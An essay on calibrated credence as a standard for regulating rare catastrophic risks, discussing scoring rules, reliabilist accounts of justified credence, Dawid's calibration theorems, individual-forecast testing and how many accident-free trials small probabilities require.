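# Calibrated credence as a standard for rare catastrophic risks

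## Calibration and what a risk rule would ask of it

A forecaster is calibrated when about 10% of the events to which she gives a 10% chance happen, about 70% of those to which she gives a 70% chance happen, and so on for every probability she uses. Meteorologists have long judged rain forecasts this way, and machine-learning researchers now apply the same check to models that attach probabilities to their answers. The check appeals to people who have to rely on someone else's probabilities because it compares forecasts with what happened. It is awkward to apply to a rare catastrophe because calibration is measured over many forecasts and outcomes, while the person deciding needs a probability for a single event that may never have happened before.

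Suppose a law lets the developer of a hazardous technology go ahead with a project only if the probability of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000. This figure is illustrative, and actual thresholds for AI systems differ from it and from one another. Any such threshold implies a judgement about how bad a catastrophe is compared with a needless halt. Suppose halting a harmless project causes a loss of 1 unit, a catastrophe causes a loss of C units, and the probability of catastrophe is p. Going ahead then has an expected loss of pC and halting has an expected loss of 1 − p, so halting is better when p exceeds 1/(1 + C). A threshold of 1 in 10,000 fits a catastrophe 9,999 times as bad as a needless halt. The law does not specify whose probability p should be.

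### Whose probability counts

The word "wrong" is ambiguous in a similar way. Derek Parfit distinguished several senses of it, which *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* discusses in The Philosophers' Magazine. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, were the agent to know all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong were the agent's beliefs about those facts true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong were the agent to believe what the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe, and were those beliefs true.

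Zimmerman's *Living with Uncertainty* makes much the same distinctions using the case of Jill, a doctor with three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A would in fact be best, but Jill believes that B would be, and the evidence available to her supports C. She ought to give A on what Zimmerman calls the Objective View, B on the Subjective View, and C on the Prospective View, which he defends. Parfit would keep all these senses of "ought". Zimmerman thinks this doesn't help Jill, who asked which drug to give and gets three answers. Whoever writes a risk rule also needs a single answer, because the project either goes ahead or stops.

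Under an objective standard, the rule is hard to apply. If "probability" refers to how things will in fact turn out, it is always 0 or 1, and the rule forbids exactly those projects that will end in catastrophe, which nobody can identify beforehand. If it refers to an objective chance, a probability that belongs to the physical situation itself, the developer needs a way to find out what that chance is. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that people can't do this even for a coin flip, because they can't determine the initial conditions completely. On his account, even casino odds depend on a choice about what to ignore. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon took more into account and built a device that predicted roulette outcomes better than the uniform odds do, which they used successfully in casinos. Finding an objective chance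 would be far harder for a project without precedent than for a roulette wheel.

The belief-relative standard has the opposite fault. It is easy to apply, since one can ask the developer what it believes, but a developer that sincerely puts the risk at 1 in a million complies even if it reached that number by wishful thinking. The reviewer of *Living with Uncertainty* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates the problem by noting that, on the Subjective View, a critic with an unjustified bias against an author ought to write the inflammatory review that he believes is best.

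That leaves the available evidence, which is probably what a regulator has in mind, but it is hard to say what counts as "available". Zimmerman concedes that he can do little to clarify the term, and his reviewer finds the view "incomplete at best, and impossible to evaluate at worst" without a clarification. The gap matters a good deal for a risk rule, because a developer might never run a cheap test that would have revealed a fault. If the available evidence is whatever the developer has on file, skipping the test helps the developer pass. If it includes results that the developer ought to have obtained, somebody must decide how much testing was due. Two experts with the same file can also disagree about the probability it supports, and the standard has no procedure for settling the disagreement.

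Zimmerman raises two further complications for thresholds. Equally probable outcomes may differ in how reliable the evidence behind them is. For example, one estimate of 1 in 10,000 may come from a long operating record and another from an afternoon's argument. Some prospects may also be so bad that they outweigh everything else however improbable they are, in which case no fixed threshold would work.

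Calibrated credence seems to let a risk rule work without a theory of evidence. A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The rule could use the credence a forecaster reports, but only if her earlier credences had matched the outcomes. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) cites this advantage, describing calibration as "model-free" and saying that the decision-maker does not have to know what information the forecaster had.

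A theorem also supports calibration. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) shows that someone who has only calibrated predictions to go on, and treats them as correct, does at least as well on average as they would with any other way of turning those predictions into actions. In the paper's example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and being without one in the rain is a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true probabilities would do best to carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain was at least 10%, and the same policy is best for someone who has only calibrated predictions. If catastrophe replaces rain and 1 in 10,000 replaces 10%, calibration seems to supply the number that the risk rule was missing.

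### Sorting and scoring forecasts

Checking calibration requires deciding which cases belong together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* defines a credence as actually calibrated when it equals the proportion of truths among relevantly similar statements. The cases treated as alike form the reference class, and the frequency of the event within that class is the base rate. Statisticians distinguish several grades of calibration, and *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) shows that many of them coincide for yes-or-no events.

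Under this definition, a credence can be perfectly calibrated even if it is very low in something true. If a coin lands heads on the first toss and tails on the next 999, for example, a credence of 0.001 that the first toss would land heads is perfectly calibrated. Critics object that a sensible measure should reward a higher credence in something true. Defenders answer that credences are meant to match frequencies, and that critics simply assume otherwise. Whichever side is right about credences in general, the example points to a problem for safety. A forecaster who gives each of a thousand chemical plants a 1-in-1,000 chance of exploding, and sees one explode, is perfectly calibrated, even though the people living beside that plant got no warning from her forecasts.

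The table uses an example in which a forecaster gives each of 100 pumps a probability of failing within the year. Thirty of them fail, so the base rate is 30%.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Failures | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 40% | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 80% |

Her forecasts of 10% and 80% are calibrated, and her 40% forecasts are too high. The most common summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error, the average distance between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts. Her error is 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03, because only the middle row has a gap.

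Gopalan and Hu have little confidence in expected calibration error. In their example, two kinds of case are equally common, and the event never happens in the first and always happens in the second. A predictor that gives 50% to both has an expected calibration error of zero. If its predictions shift slightly, to 49% for the first kind and 51% for the second, the error rises to 0.49, even though the new predictions distinguish the two kinds and the old ones did not. Practitioners often sort predictions into bins to avoid this problem, but in this example the binned error is either zero or nearly one half, depending on whether the number of bins is odd or even.

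The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures more than calibration. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better. A pump that fails after a forecast of 80% adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the total, and one that survives the same forecast adds 0.64. Over the 100 pumps, the squared differences add up to 4.5 for the first row, 6.6 for the second and 3.2 for the third. The total is 14.3, so the Brier score is 0.143.

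The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that a forecaster minimises her expected penalty only by reporting her true credence. If that credence is q and she reports p, her expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on her report, and it is zero when p = q. The logarithmic score, which *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) also lists as strictly proper, is the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. If a catastrophe occurs, a forecaster who said 1 in 10,000 receives a penalty of 9.2, using natural logarithms, and one who said 1 in 100 receives 4.6. Under the Brier score, their penalties are 0.9998 and 0.9801.

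In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration term, which meteorologists call reliability, is the average squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency. Its best value is zero, and for the pumps it is 0.3 × 0.10² = 0.003. Resolution is the average squared gap between each row's observed frequency and the base rate. It measures how well the forecasts separate pumps that fail from pumps that last. The first row contributes 0.5 × 0.20² = 0.020, the second contributes nothing because its pumps failed at the base rate, and the third contributes 0.2 × 0.50² = 0.050. Resolution is therefore 0.070. Uncertainty depends only on the pumps and is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.210. Together, the three terms give the expected total, 0.003 − 0.070 + 0.210 = 0.143.

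A second forecaster knows nothing about any particular pump and gives every one a 30% chance of failing. Thirty in a hundred fail, so she is perfectly calibrated, and better calibrated than the first forecaster. But her resolution is zero, and her Brier score of 0.210 is much worse than his. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats this constant forecast as the benchmark, so that a forecast is useful only if its resolution is larger than its calibration error. Calibration does not even require knowing the base rate in advance. According to *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026), randomised strategies can achieve calibration over a sequence of forecasts without any knowledge of the process behind the events, so calibration alone does not show expertise.

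Resolution can also mislead when read alone. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judge whether pictures show blast cells, which are immature blood cells. Half of the pictures do, so always answering 50% gives perfect calibration and no resolution. A person who is certain and wrong every time has the worst possible calibration error, 1, but also the highest possible resolution, 0.25, because her answers separate the two kinds of cell perfectly.

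The constant forecast is the main worry for the 1-in-10,000 rule. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 projects each carry a 5% chance of catastrophe, that the rest carry none, and that the expected five catastrophes follow. A forecaster who says 1 in 20,000 for every project is calibrated, and every project passes. A forecaster who can identify the 100 dangerous projects, and says 5% for those and zero for the others, is also calibrated, and with her forecasts the rule stops all five catastrophes. Gopalan and Hu's theorem holds for both forecasters, but it guarantees only the best use of the predictions one has. When every project has the same prediction, the only choice is to let them all through or stop them all.

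### One case, and very small numbers

A regulator could respond by demanding resolution as well as calibration, and would still face two difficulties, which need separate treatment.

One problem is the step from many cases to a single case. Gopalan and Hu point out that one calibrated predictor may give a 60% chance of rain on a day for which another gives 30%. They don't contradict each other, because each number is an average over a different set of days. Among the 100,000 projects, two perfectly calibrated forecasters can likewise fall on opposite sides of the legal threshold, with one giving a risk of 1 in 20,000 and the other 1 in 20 for the same one of the hundred dangerous projects. In a real medical case, Angelina Jolie's doctors told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, a figure that presumably came from data on women with a particular genetic mutation. Whether it was *her*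 risk depends on what one takes individual risk to be, and Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, contrasts "groupist" and "individualist" understandings of probability. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects that people who read a calibrated score as an individual's probability give no argument for doing so. Höltgen, by contrast, thinks that good calibration in the past gives some reason, perhaps a small one, to trust the next prediction, but that it is too much to hope for calibration across only a few grave decisions.

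Calibration is also hard to measure when the forecast risks are very small, and this would remain a problem even if the step to the single case were sound. The pump table works because every row contains failures. A row of 1,000 forecasts at 1 in 10,000 has an expected count of one tenth of a failure, so it will most likely show none, even if the true risk is twice as high. An airline industry with millions of flights might have enough data to measure the frequency in such a row well, but an engineer would still have to decide whether a new aircraft belongs in the same row as the old ones.

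## From a good track record to one estimate

An engineer who asks whether a new aircraft is similar enough to the old ones to be grouped with them is asking how far a track record applies. A track record is a source's past forecasts and their known outcomes. People usually reason that if a forecaster's past probabilities matched what happened, her method is reliable, so a new estimate from the same method deserves trust.

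A meteorologist's good track record is a good reason to trust her estimate of the chance of rain tomorrow. She uses much the same instruments and models every day, and thousands of past days resemble tomorrow. A track record is weaker evidence when the forecaster is estimating the probability that a new technology will cause a catastrophe. Her past success may have depended on conditions that no longer hold, and it may be unclear whether she is still using the same method. Even a reliable method can produce a poor estimate in a particular case.

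### From past success to a reliable method

The word "reliable" has a technical use in the theory of knowledge. According to Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. For example, someone is justified in believing that it is raining if she looked out of the window, but not if she merely wants it to rain. This account does not apply directly to credences, because a credence of 0.6 is neither true nor false.

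In *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, Dunn uses calibration to extend the account. Dunn groups statements by the credence a process assigns them. The share of true statements in each group is that group's truth-ratio, and the calibration term of the Brier score measures the process's reliability.

Dunn uses an example about birds to explain why we shouldn't use the whole Brier score. One birdwatcher has a credence of 0.7 that there is a cardinal in the tree whenever she sees a red patch, and 70% of red patches are cardinals. Another has a credence of 0.6 that there is a blue jay whenever he sees a blue patch, although 95% of blue patches are blue jays. Her average Brier score is 0.21 and his is 0.17, so he does better, even though he misjudges his evidence badly and she judges hers exactly right.

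The collection should also include the credences that the process would produce in nearby cases, as well as those it has actually produced. Dunn imagines a crazy professor who lies to the first, third and fifth students to ask him a question each day, and tells the truth to the second, fourth and sixth. By luck, Jane has always been an even-numbered visitor. Everything she has learned from him is true, but her way of learning it is unreliable, because she could easily have arrived one place earlier. To find the nearby cases, we keep the process fixed and vary its surroundings. Accidental regularities may change, but non-accidental ones, such as laws of nature, may not. Dunn admits that this distinction is vague.

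It can matter a great deal, as his example of a broken finger shows. One doctor looks only for swelling, and has a credence of 0.7 that any swollen finger is broken. A colleague also asks about pain, and has a credence of 0.9 if it is severe and 0.5 if it is slight. Of 100 patients with swollen fingers, 50 have severe pain, and 45 of these have a broken finger. Of the 50 with slight pain, 25 have a broken finger, so both doctors are perfectly calibrated on these patients. But suppose the even split between severe and slight pain was an accident, and next year 80% of the patients have severe pain. The share of broken fingers rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%. The doctor who asks about pain is still calibrated, but the other doctor's credence is now 12 percentage points too low, even though their calibration records were equally good.

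A track record alone therefore cannot show that a method is reliable in Dunn's sense. A regulator would also need to know why the method worked. An expert who has estimated the risk of industrial accidents through thirty years without a major accident may be like the doctor who looks only for swelling, and the outcomes from those years might not reveal it.

Tang argues in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence* that calibration is not enough to justify a credence, even when the calibration is no accident. A forecaster who always announces her city's long-run frequency of rain, 20%, would still be calibrated if circumstances were slightly different, but her credence of 0.2 is unjustified on a day when her data strongly indicate rain.

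Tang therefore starts from the evidence on which a credence rests, which he calls its ground. A credence of x is justified only if the objective probability that the statement is true, given that ground, is about x. The person must also have no fuller ground that would give a different probability. Someone who seems to see an elephant but ignores her memory of taking a drug that causes elephant hallucinations fails this second condition. So would a developer that quotes its industry's accident rate while holding a test report that reveals a fault. Tang uses "objective probability" to mean a hypothetical frequency, roughly how often such statements would be true in cases with the same ground.

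Tang's account also covers events that can happen only once. Suppose Ida hears her biology teacher say that Darwin was born in 1809, and forms a credence of 0.9 that he was. Darwin's birth cannot be repeated, so its frequency is no use for judging her credence. Tang instead counts the other cases in which Ida has a credence of 0.9 in something about Darwin because her biology teacher said it. If about 90% of those statements are true, her credence may well be justified. A regulator could try the same with an estimate of a catastrophe's probability, by checking other estimates that the forecaster reached through similar reasoning, whatever their subject.

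### One estimate, many methods

It is hard to say which reasoning counts as similar. We could say that Ida formed her credence by hearing a human being assert something, by hearing a teacher assert something, by hearing her own biology teacher talk about Darwin, or by hearing that teacher talk about Darwin in a low-pitched voice. Each description is correct, but each picks out a different set of cases, which may have a different truth-ratio. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it arises whenever we judge a credence by the process that produced it.

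Tang borrows William Alston's reply that the actual psychological mechanism behind a belief determines which cases to count. If the mechanism in Ida responds to her biology teacher talking about Darwin, whatever the pitch of the teacher's voice, then the cases to count are all those in which the teacher talks to her about Darwin. The reply assumes that one definite mechanism produces each belief, and Tang does not claim that it solves the problem completely. A regulator would also have trouble identifying the mechanism behind someone else's belief.

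Pettigrew (2018), in *What is justified credence?*, prefers an answer from Juan Comesaña, which describes the process by the evidence used. The process is then "forming a credence of x in statement X on ground g", and nothing broader. With this answer, he argues, Dunn's account and Tang's turn out to be the same. A process described so narrowly only ever produces one credence, x. For Dunn it is reliable if x is close to the truth-ratio, which is the share of nearby cases with ground g in which X is true. That share is more or less what Tang means by the objective probability of X given g. Both accounts then require that

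P(X | g) ≈ x.

To get this result, Pettigrew has to replace Tang's condition about fuller grounds. He asks separately whether a credence fits the evidence the person based it on and whether it fits all the evidence she has. For example, suppose an urn holds 50 white balls and 50 black ones, numbered from 1 to 100. Someone draws ball 73 and sees that it is white, but attends only to the number and has a credence of 0.5 that ball 73 is white. Her credence fits the evidence she used but not all the evidence she has. A risk rule would need an estimate that fits both.

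Comesaña's answer makes the process definite, but it leaves the forecaster with no track record for that process. If the process is "giving this catastrophe 1 in 10,000 on this evidence", it includes only cases in which someone holds this evidence about this catastrophe, and almost all of those are hypothetical. The forecaster's thousand earlier forecasts came from other processes, because they concerned other subjects and rested on other evidence.

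To use the track record, a regulator must describe the process more broadly and choose how broadly. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Dawid asks how likely a man called Sam is to die within 12 months. One could use the death rate among people of Sam's age and sex, or also match his smoking, drinking and activity level. Each added detail changes the answer and shrinks the group, until it contains only Sam.

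Dawid also describes a student, Karl, who is about to take a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be the rate at which he fails his other exams, or the rate at which other students fail statistics. Both are defensible, and they will usually differ. Combining them is possible in principle but takes advanced mathematics. A forecaster with a good general record who turns to a subject that other forecasters find hard is in much the same position as Karl.

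The table gives an invented example. A forecaster has given a probability of 10% to each of 1,000 events whose outcomes are now known. She is calibrated on elections, poorly calibrated on new technology and untested on catastrophes.

| Her forecasts of 10% | Number | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| New technology | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Catastrophes | 0 | 0 | unknown |
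| All subjects | 1,000 | 120 | 12% |

She now gives a 10% chance that a new technology will cause a catastrophe within ten years. If we count this as one more of her forecasts, her record is close to perfect, because the events she gives a 10% chance happen 12% of the time. If we count it as a forecast about new technology, the events she gives a 10% chance happen 30% of the time. If we count it as a forecast about a catastrophe, she has no record. The 12% also depends on which questions she happened to answer. If she had answered 100 about elections and 900 about technology, with the same skill at each, it would have been 28%.

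Most people would say the technology row is more relevant than the election row, and they would probably be right, because forecasts about technology are likely to rest on more similar evidence. But this is a judgement about how she reasons, which they cannot get from the table.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, ask how readers would react if the two of them predicted an 80% probability of aliens landing on earth in the next ten years. Readers would ask for the evidence, because "probabilities carry no authority by themselves". If the prediction came instead from the election forecaster, and candidates to whom she gives an 80% chance do win 80% of the time, her record still seems to give no reason to take the landing more seriously. Her election forecasts draw on polls and past results, and she has nothing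 comparable for aliens, so in Tang's terms the record gives a frequency for the wrong ground.

Forecasting skill may be partly general. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, do well on many subjects, perhaps because they are good at judging how much they don't know. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* considers this possibility but objects that a checked record describes a forecaster's overall policy, not any individual estimate. The objection is sound, but the record is still of some use. Someone with a good record on many subjects has probably learned to avoid extreme probabilities when her evidence is thin. If she gave aliens 80%, we would urgently want to know what she had seen, though we would still need to hear it before acting. This argument doesn't settle the empirical question of whether people who are accurate on short-run questions also have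 sound views about long-run risk.

### Why a match with frequencies matters

Pettigrew asks why it would matter that an estimate matched the frequency for its ground, even if everyone agreed on the method. A credence can match many other quantities, such as the proportion of people with the same evidence who have any opinion on the question. Neither Dunn nor Tang explains why matching the truth-ratio matters more than matching these others. Pettigrew calls this the connection problem.

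A perfectly calibrated person can be less accurate than a miscalibrated one, so it isn't enough to answer that calibration is good in itself. Pettigrew, citing Teddy Seidenfeld, points out that someone who gives 0.5 to a statement and 0.5 to its negation is perfectly calibrated. Someone who gives them 0.99 and 0.01 is certain to be miscalibrated on that pair, even if the statement is true and she is almost exactly right.

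Pettigrew's solution starts from accuracy, meaning closeness to the truth. On his view, a credence is justified if, given its ground, no other credence has a much higher expected accuracy. When a strictly proper scoring rule measures accuracy, the credence with the highest expected accuracy equals the objective probability given the ground. He therefore arrives at the same condition, P(X | g) ≈ x, but gives a reason for it. A daily rain forecaster who meets this condition will tend to get observably better scores over many days. But a single unprecedented event provides only one score, and nobody can observe the objective probability on which the expected accuracy depends.

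Beddor, in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, objects that all three accounts let a person violate Bayesian norms, such as the rule that credences must obey the laws of probability, and still count as fully justified. He proposes instead that the reliability of a person's starting credences, those held before any evidence, is their average accuracy across all relevantly similar situations. If a statement is true in 75% of those situations, the most reliable credence in it is 0.75. The result depends on which situations count as similar, and Beddor leaves open whether they are those close to the actual situation or those with normal conditions. For a rare catastrophe, that choice could determine whether a project passes the threshold. If the "normal" situations exclude the unusual conditions in which disasters tend to start, the most reliable credence will be too low.

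Höltgen gives a more practical reason for wanting calibration, but it depends on a condition that catastrophes don't meet. In his broad sense of the word, predictions are calibrated on a set of events if they add up to the number of those events that occur. Such predictions show how many events will occur but not which ones, which is enough when every event matters equally, as with a repeated bet that always pays the same. He proves that if predictions are calibrated on every set of events with equal stakes, the policy with the highest expected utility also produces the most actual utility over the whole series.

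If a catastrophe would outweigh everything else in the series, no other event has equal stakes, so it forms a set of one. The only exactly calibrated prediction on that set is 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it does not. Höltgen also gives versions of the result for approximate calibration, but these help little here, because any low prediction is approximately calibrated on a single catastrophe as long as it does not happen.

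### What the long run settles

Dawid also approaches the problem from the other end. He supposes that a forecaster has already given a probability to every event in an endless series, and asks how tightly the outcomes constrain her numbers. She gives event k the probability p_k on the information then available, and e_k is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. He distinguishes four grades of calibration, of increasing strictness. The weakest, overall calibration, requires only that her average forecast be close to the proportion of events that happen, for large N:

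(p₁ + … + p_N) / N ≈ (e₁ + … + e_N) / N

Probability calibration, the familiar kind, requires the same agreement between forecasts and observed frequency among all forecasts with a given value, such as 30%. If wet and dry days alternate, a forecaster who always says 50% passes both tests. She fails subset calibration, which requires agreement on any set of days that a tester picks without regard to the weather or to her information. If the tester picks every second day, for example, it rains on all of those days or none of them, though she said 50% each time.

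Information-based calibration is the strictest grade. The tester may use everything the forecaster knew at the time to choose which days to check, such as Tuesdays that followed two wet days. Suppose the barometer falls on half of all days, in no regular pattern, and rain always follows. A forecaster who ignores the barometer and always says 50% will pass any test that selects days by the calendar, but she will fail a test that selects the days after a fall. Dawid calls forecasts valid if they use only the available information and pass every test of this kind.

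In 1982 Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster, one whose credences obey the laws of probability, must be certain that her own forecasts will be calibrated in the long run. This holds for all four grades. If she gives an event the probability p, she thinks her error, e − p, will be 1 − p with probability p and −p with probability 1 − p, so her expected error is p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0. If a tester picks days using only the forecaster's own information, she is sure that her errors on those days will average out to zero as the days accumulate.

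Calibration is thus a fair test of a coherent forecaster. If she fails it, she was wrong about something she was certain of, and this discredits her whole set of credences. But a regulator should give no weight to her certainty that she will pass, because every coherent forecaster is certain of this, even one whose forecasts are badly wrong.

Dawid also shows that if two forecasters use the same information and both are valid, the gap between their forecasts must shrink towards zero as the series goes on. Because both sets of forecasts depend only on shared information, a tester may use as a subset the days on which one forecaster's probability is at least 0.01 higher than the other's. If there were infinitely many such days, both forecasters' average probabilities on them would have to match the same frequency of rain while differing by at least 0.01, which is impossible. So there are only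 finitely many. In the long run, the outcomes almost determine the probabilities of individual days, without assuming that the days are alike.

The finitely many exceptions may include the case that the regulator cares about. Changing any finite number of forecasts in a valid set, by any amount, leaves the set valid. If a forecaster changes one estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2, the average of a million forecasts moves by less than a millionth, and the long-run average does not move at all. Dawid accepts that his approach therefore gives no definitive risk for any single individual. The convergence also requires forecasters to have the same information. A better-informed forecaster can differ from a less informed one forever while both remain valid. On days when the less informed forecaster gives 40%, the other's forecasts will vary, but their average will approach 40%.

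There may also be no way to construct valid forecasts. Dawid cites a 1985 proof by the statistician Oakes that no system of forecasting from the available information can guarantee this strict kind of calibration for every possible sequence of outcomes. For example, any fixed system would fail if it rained whenever the system gave a probability below 50% and stayed dry otherwise. A tester who knew the system could pick out the days with forecasts below 50%, and it would rain on all of them. The randomised strategies that achieve ordinary calibration on any sequence avoid this problem because nobody can know the forecast before the random draw.

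### Testing and disputing individual forecasts

A regulator has no infinite series, and might ask instead for a finite test of whether each individual estimate is right. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, show that no such test exists for an ordinary, deterministic forecaster, meaning one who always gives the same forecast for the same case. Their forecaster gives a probability distribution for a quantity that can take any value in a range, such as a temperature. Calibration on average requires, for example, that the true value fall below her median half the time, which could happen even if it always fell below her median for men and above it for women. Individual calibration requires such agreement between forecast and outcome for every single case. A deterministic forecaster can achieve it only by giving the true distribution every time.

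Zhao and colleagues prove that no finite set of data can verify that individual forecasts are accurate when exact repeats of a case have zero probability. For any test that a deterministic forecaster has some chance of passing, there is another way the world could be in which her individual forecasts are badly wrong and she is at least as likely to pass.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) gives an example of a similar obstacle for yes-or-no events. Imagine one world in which the probability of rain is 1/2 every day. In another, God picked a random set of days before the start of time, and the probability of rain is 1 on those days and 0 on all others. Nobody could use the record of wet and dry days to tell which world they were in. Yet a forecaster who always says 50% is right every day in the first world and off by 50 percentage points every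 day in the second.

Zhao and colleagues get round their own impossibility result by letting the forecaster randomise. For the same case, she sometimes gives a median that is too high and sometimes one that is too low, in such proportions that the true value falls below her median half the time. Finite data can confirm a condition sufficient for this. But the guarantee covers her random draws, and it is lost if she averages them into a single forecast. The same project might therefore pass a legal threshold on one draw and fail it on the next.

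Comparing two forecasters is more promising than testing one alone, because a comparison can sometimes distinguish an expert from a pretender. Roth and colleagues cite a 2003 theorem by Sandroni about tests of a single forecaster. If someone who knows the true probabilities is sure to pass such a test, an algorithm without that knowledge can pass it too, whatever happens.

The method that Roth and colleagues propose rests on such a comparison. Suppose that two models differ by more than ε on a share α of all cases. Sort these disputed cases according to which model gives the higher probability. At least one of the two groups must contain half of the disputed cases or more, a share of at least α/2. In that group the models' average predictions differ by more than ε, so at least one average is ε/2 or more away from the observed frequency. The share of cases multiplied by the squared gap is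 then at least

(α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8.

The parties now shift the faulty model's predictions for that group until their average is right, which lowers the model's squared error by at least this amount. They then compare the models again and repeat the correction. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the process must end, and it ends only when the models agree on nearly every case. The models may still be wrong, because comparing them does not reveal a mistake they share.

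In the earlier example of a hundred dangerous projects, one calibrated forecaster gave each project a 1 in 20,000 risk of catastrophe and another gave each a 1 in 20 risk. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.005 under the lower figure and 5 under the higher one. If all the projects go ahead, the outcomes will almost certainly settle the dispute, but if the higher figure is right, there will be about five catastrophes. If only one such project exists, it will probably end safely whichever forecaster is right, and a safe outcome would not settle the dispute.

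Roth and colleagues discuss what to do when two models have come to agree on 99% of people but still disagree on the other 1%, which includes Kasey. Nobody can say what his true probability is, but there are few people like him, so it is practical to take more care over them, by referring them to a panel of experts or by using whichever prediction favours them. An unprecedented catastrophe is always a disputed case like Kasey's. A cautious regulator could adapt this advice by using the higher of two disputed risk estimates. A panel would be less help, because its members would have no tested record on the subject either.

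### What limited confidence is worth

Dawid nevertheless thinks that a good record gives people some reason to trust a forecaster's individual estimates. He imagines assessing the risk that Cain, a prisoner up for parole, will commit a violent act within 24 months. He would consider everything he knew about Cain and people like him, and settle on the odds at which he would bet. Others could then test his forecasts against the outcomes in suitably chosen groups. They would be entitled to discount what he says about Cain if he did badly, but could have "some limited confidence" in his number if he passed a suitable range of tests. His argument is an informal analogy with his convergence theorem, in which valid forecasters end up close together. Similarly, a forecaster who has passed many tests can be expected to give estimates close to those of others who have passed them.

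The reply depends on having enough relevant data. Many prisoners have come up for parole before Cain, and a tester can see what they did. Dawid also recommends giving up some detail to make forecasts easier to test. A forecast that uses every detail about Cain is hard to check, because hardly anyone shares those details. One that uses a few simple characteristics is less precise, but it can be checked on many similar people, and a statute could specify which characteristics to use. That might work for a chemical plant of a common design. For an unprecedented event, any description broad enough to place it in a large group with known outcomes will probably leave out whatever makes it unprecedented.

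A regulator can then test the forecaster only on other questions. These tests are still useful, mainly for ruling people out. If events that a forecaster gives a 1% chance happen 10% of the time for every new technology she has dealt with, it would be reckless to assume that she does better on the dangerous ones. A good record on varied subjects is also some reason to prefer her to an untested rival with the same evidence, and to believe that an event she calls very unlikely is unlikely. It is a much weaker reason to accept 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, because she could have given either figure with the same record. To choose between them, the regulator has to examine the evidence and reasoning behind her estimate.

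## How many observations a small probability needs

The most direct evidence for an estimate of 1 in 10,000 is a count of runs and accidents. If a company has run the same hazardous process many times under the same conditions, a regulator can ask how many accident-free runs would rule out a higher risk.

### The rule of three

Suppose that n trials have all ended safely, that each carried the same probability p of an accident, and that the trials were independent, so that the outcome of one did not change the probabilities for the others. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

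(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of failure is about 3/n. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is at most one failure per billion hours. Demonstrating that at the same confidence level takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single unit.

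The bound means that if p were any higher, a record this clean would turn up less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that p has a 95% probability of being lower. Someone who starts out treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and updates on the record, ends up 95% confident in almost exactly the same bound, but few people would think a 90% chance of disaster as likely beforehand as a 1% chance.

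Small samples easily miss rare events. The statistician Jess Graves (2025) gives the example of a drug trial with 100 patients and a side effect that occurs in 1% of people. The trial has nearly a 37% chance of showing no cases.

Safe systems can also easily fail the test. If the true risk is 1 in 20,000, half the legal limit, the chance of completing 30,000 trials without an accident is only 22%. At 1 in 100,000, it is 74%. A system that has one accident can still pass, but supporting the 1-in-10,000 limit then takes about 47,000 trials in total instead of 30,000. With two accidents, it takes about 63,000.

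### Quiet years and accidents

Many hazards have a record of a few decades, far short of 30,000 trials. By Bayes' theorem, such a record multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by its probability under the first divided by its probability under the second.

Suppose one expert puts the annual risk of a disaster at 1% and another puts it at one in a million. The probability of thirty years without the disaster is 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74, if the first expert is right, and almost exactly 1 if the second is. Thirty such years therefore multiply the odds in favour of the first expert by about 0.74. A regulator who began by thinking the two experts equally likely to be right would still give the first a 43% chance, although their estimates differ by a factor of 10,000.

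The record can settle the dispute quickly only if a disaster happens. A disaster in a given year has a probability of 0.01 on the first view and 0.000001 on the second, so one disaster multiplies the odds in favour of the first view by 10,000. A regulator who had favoured the second view by 1,000 to 1 would now favour the first by 10 to 1. Cancelling that effect would take more than 900 years without a disaster.

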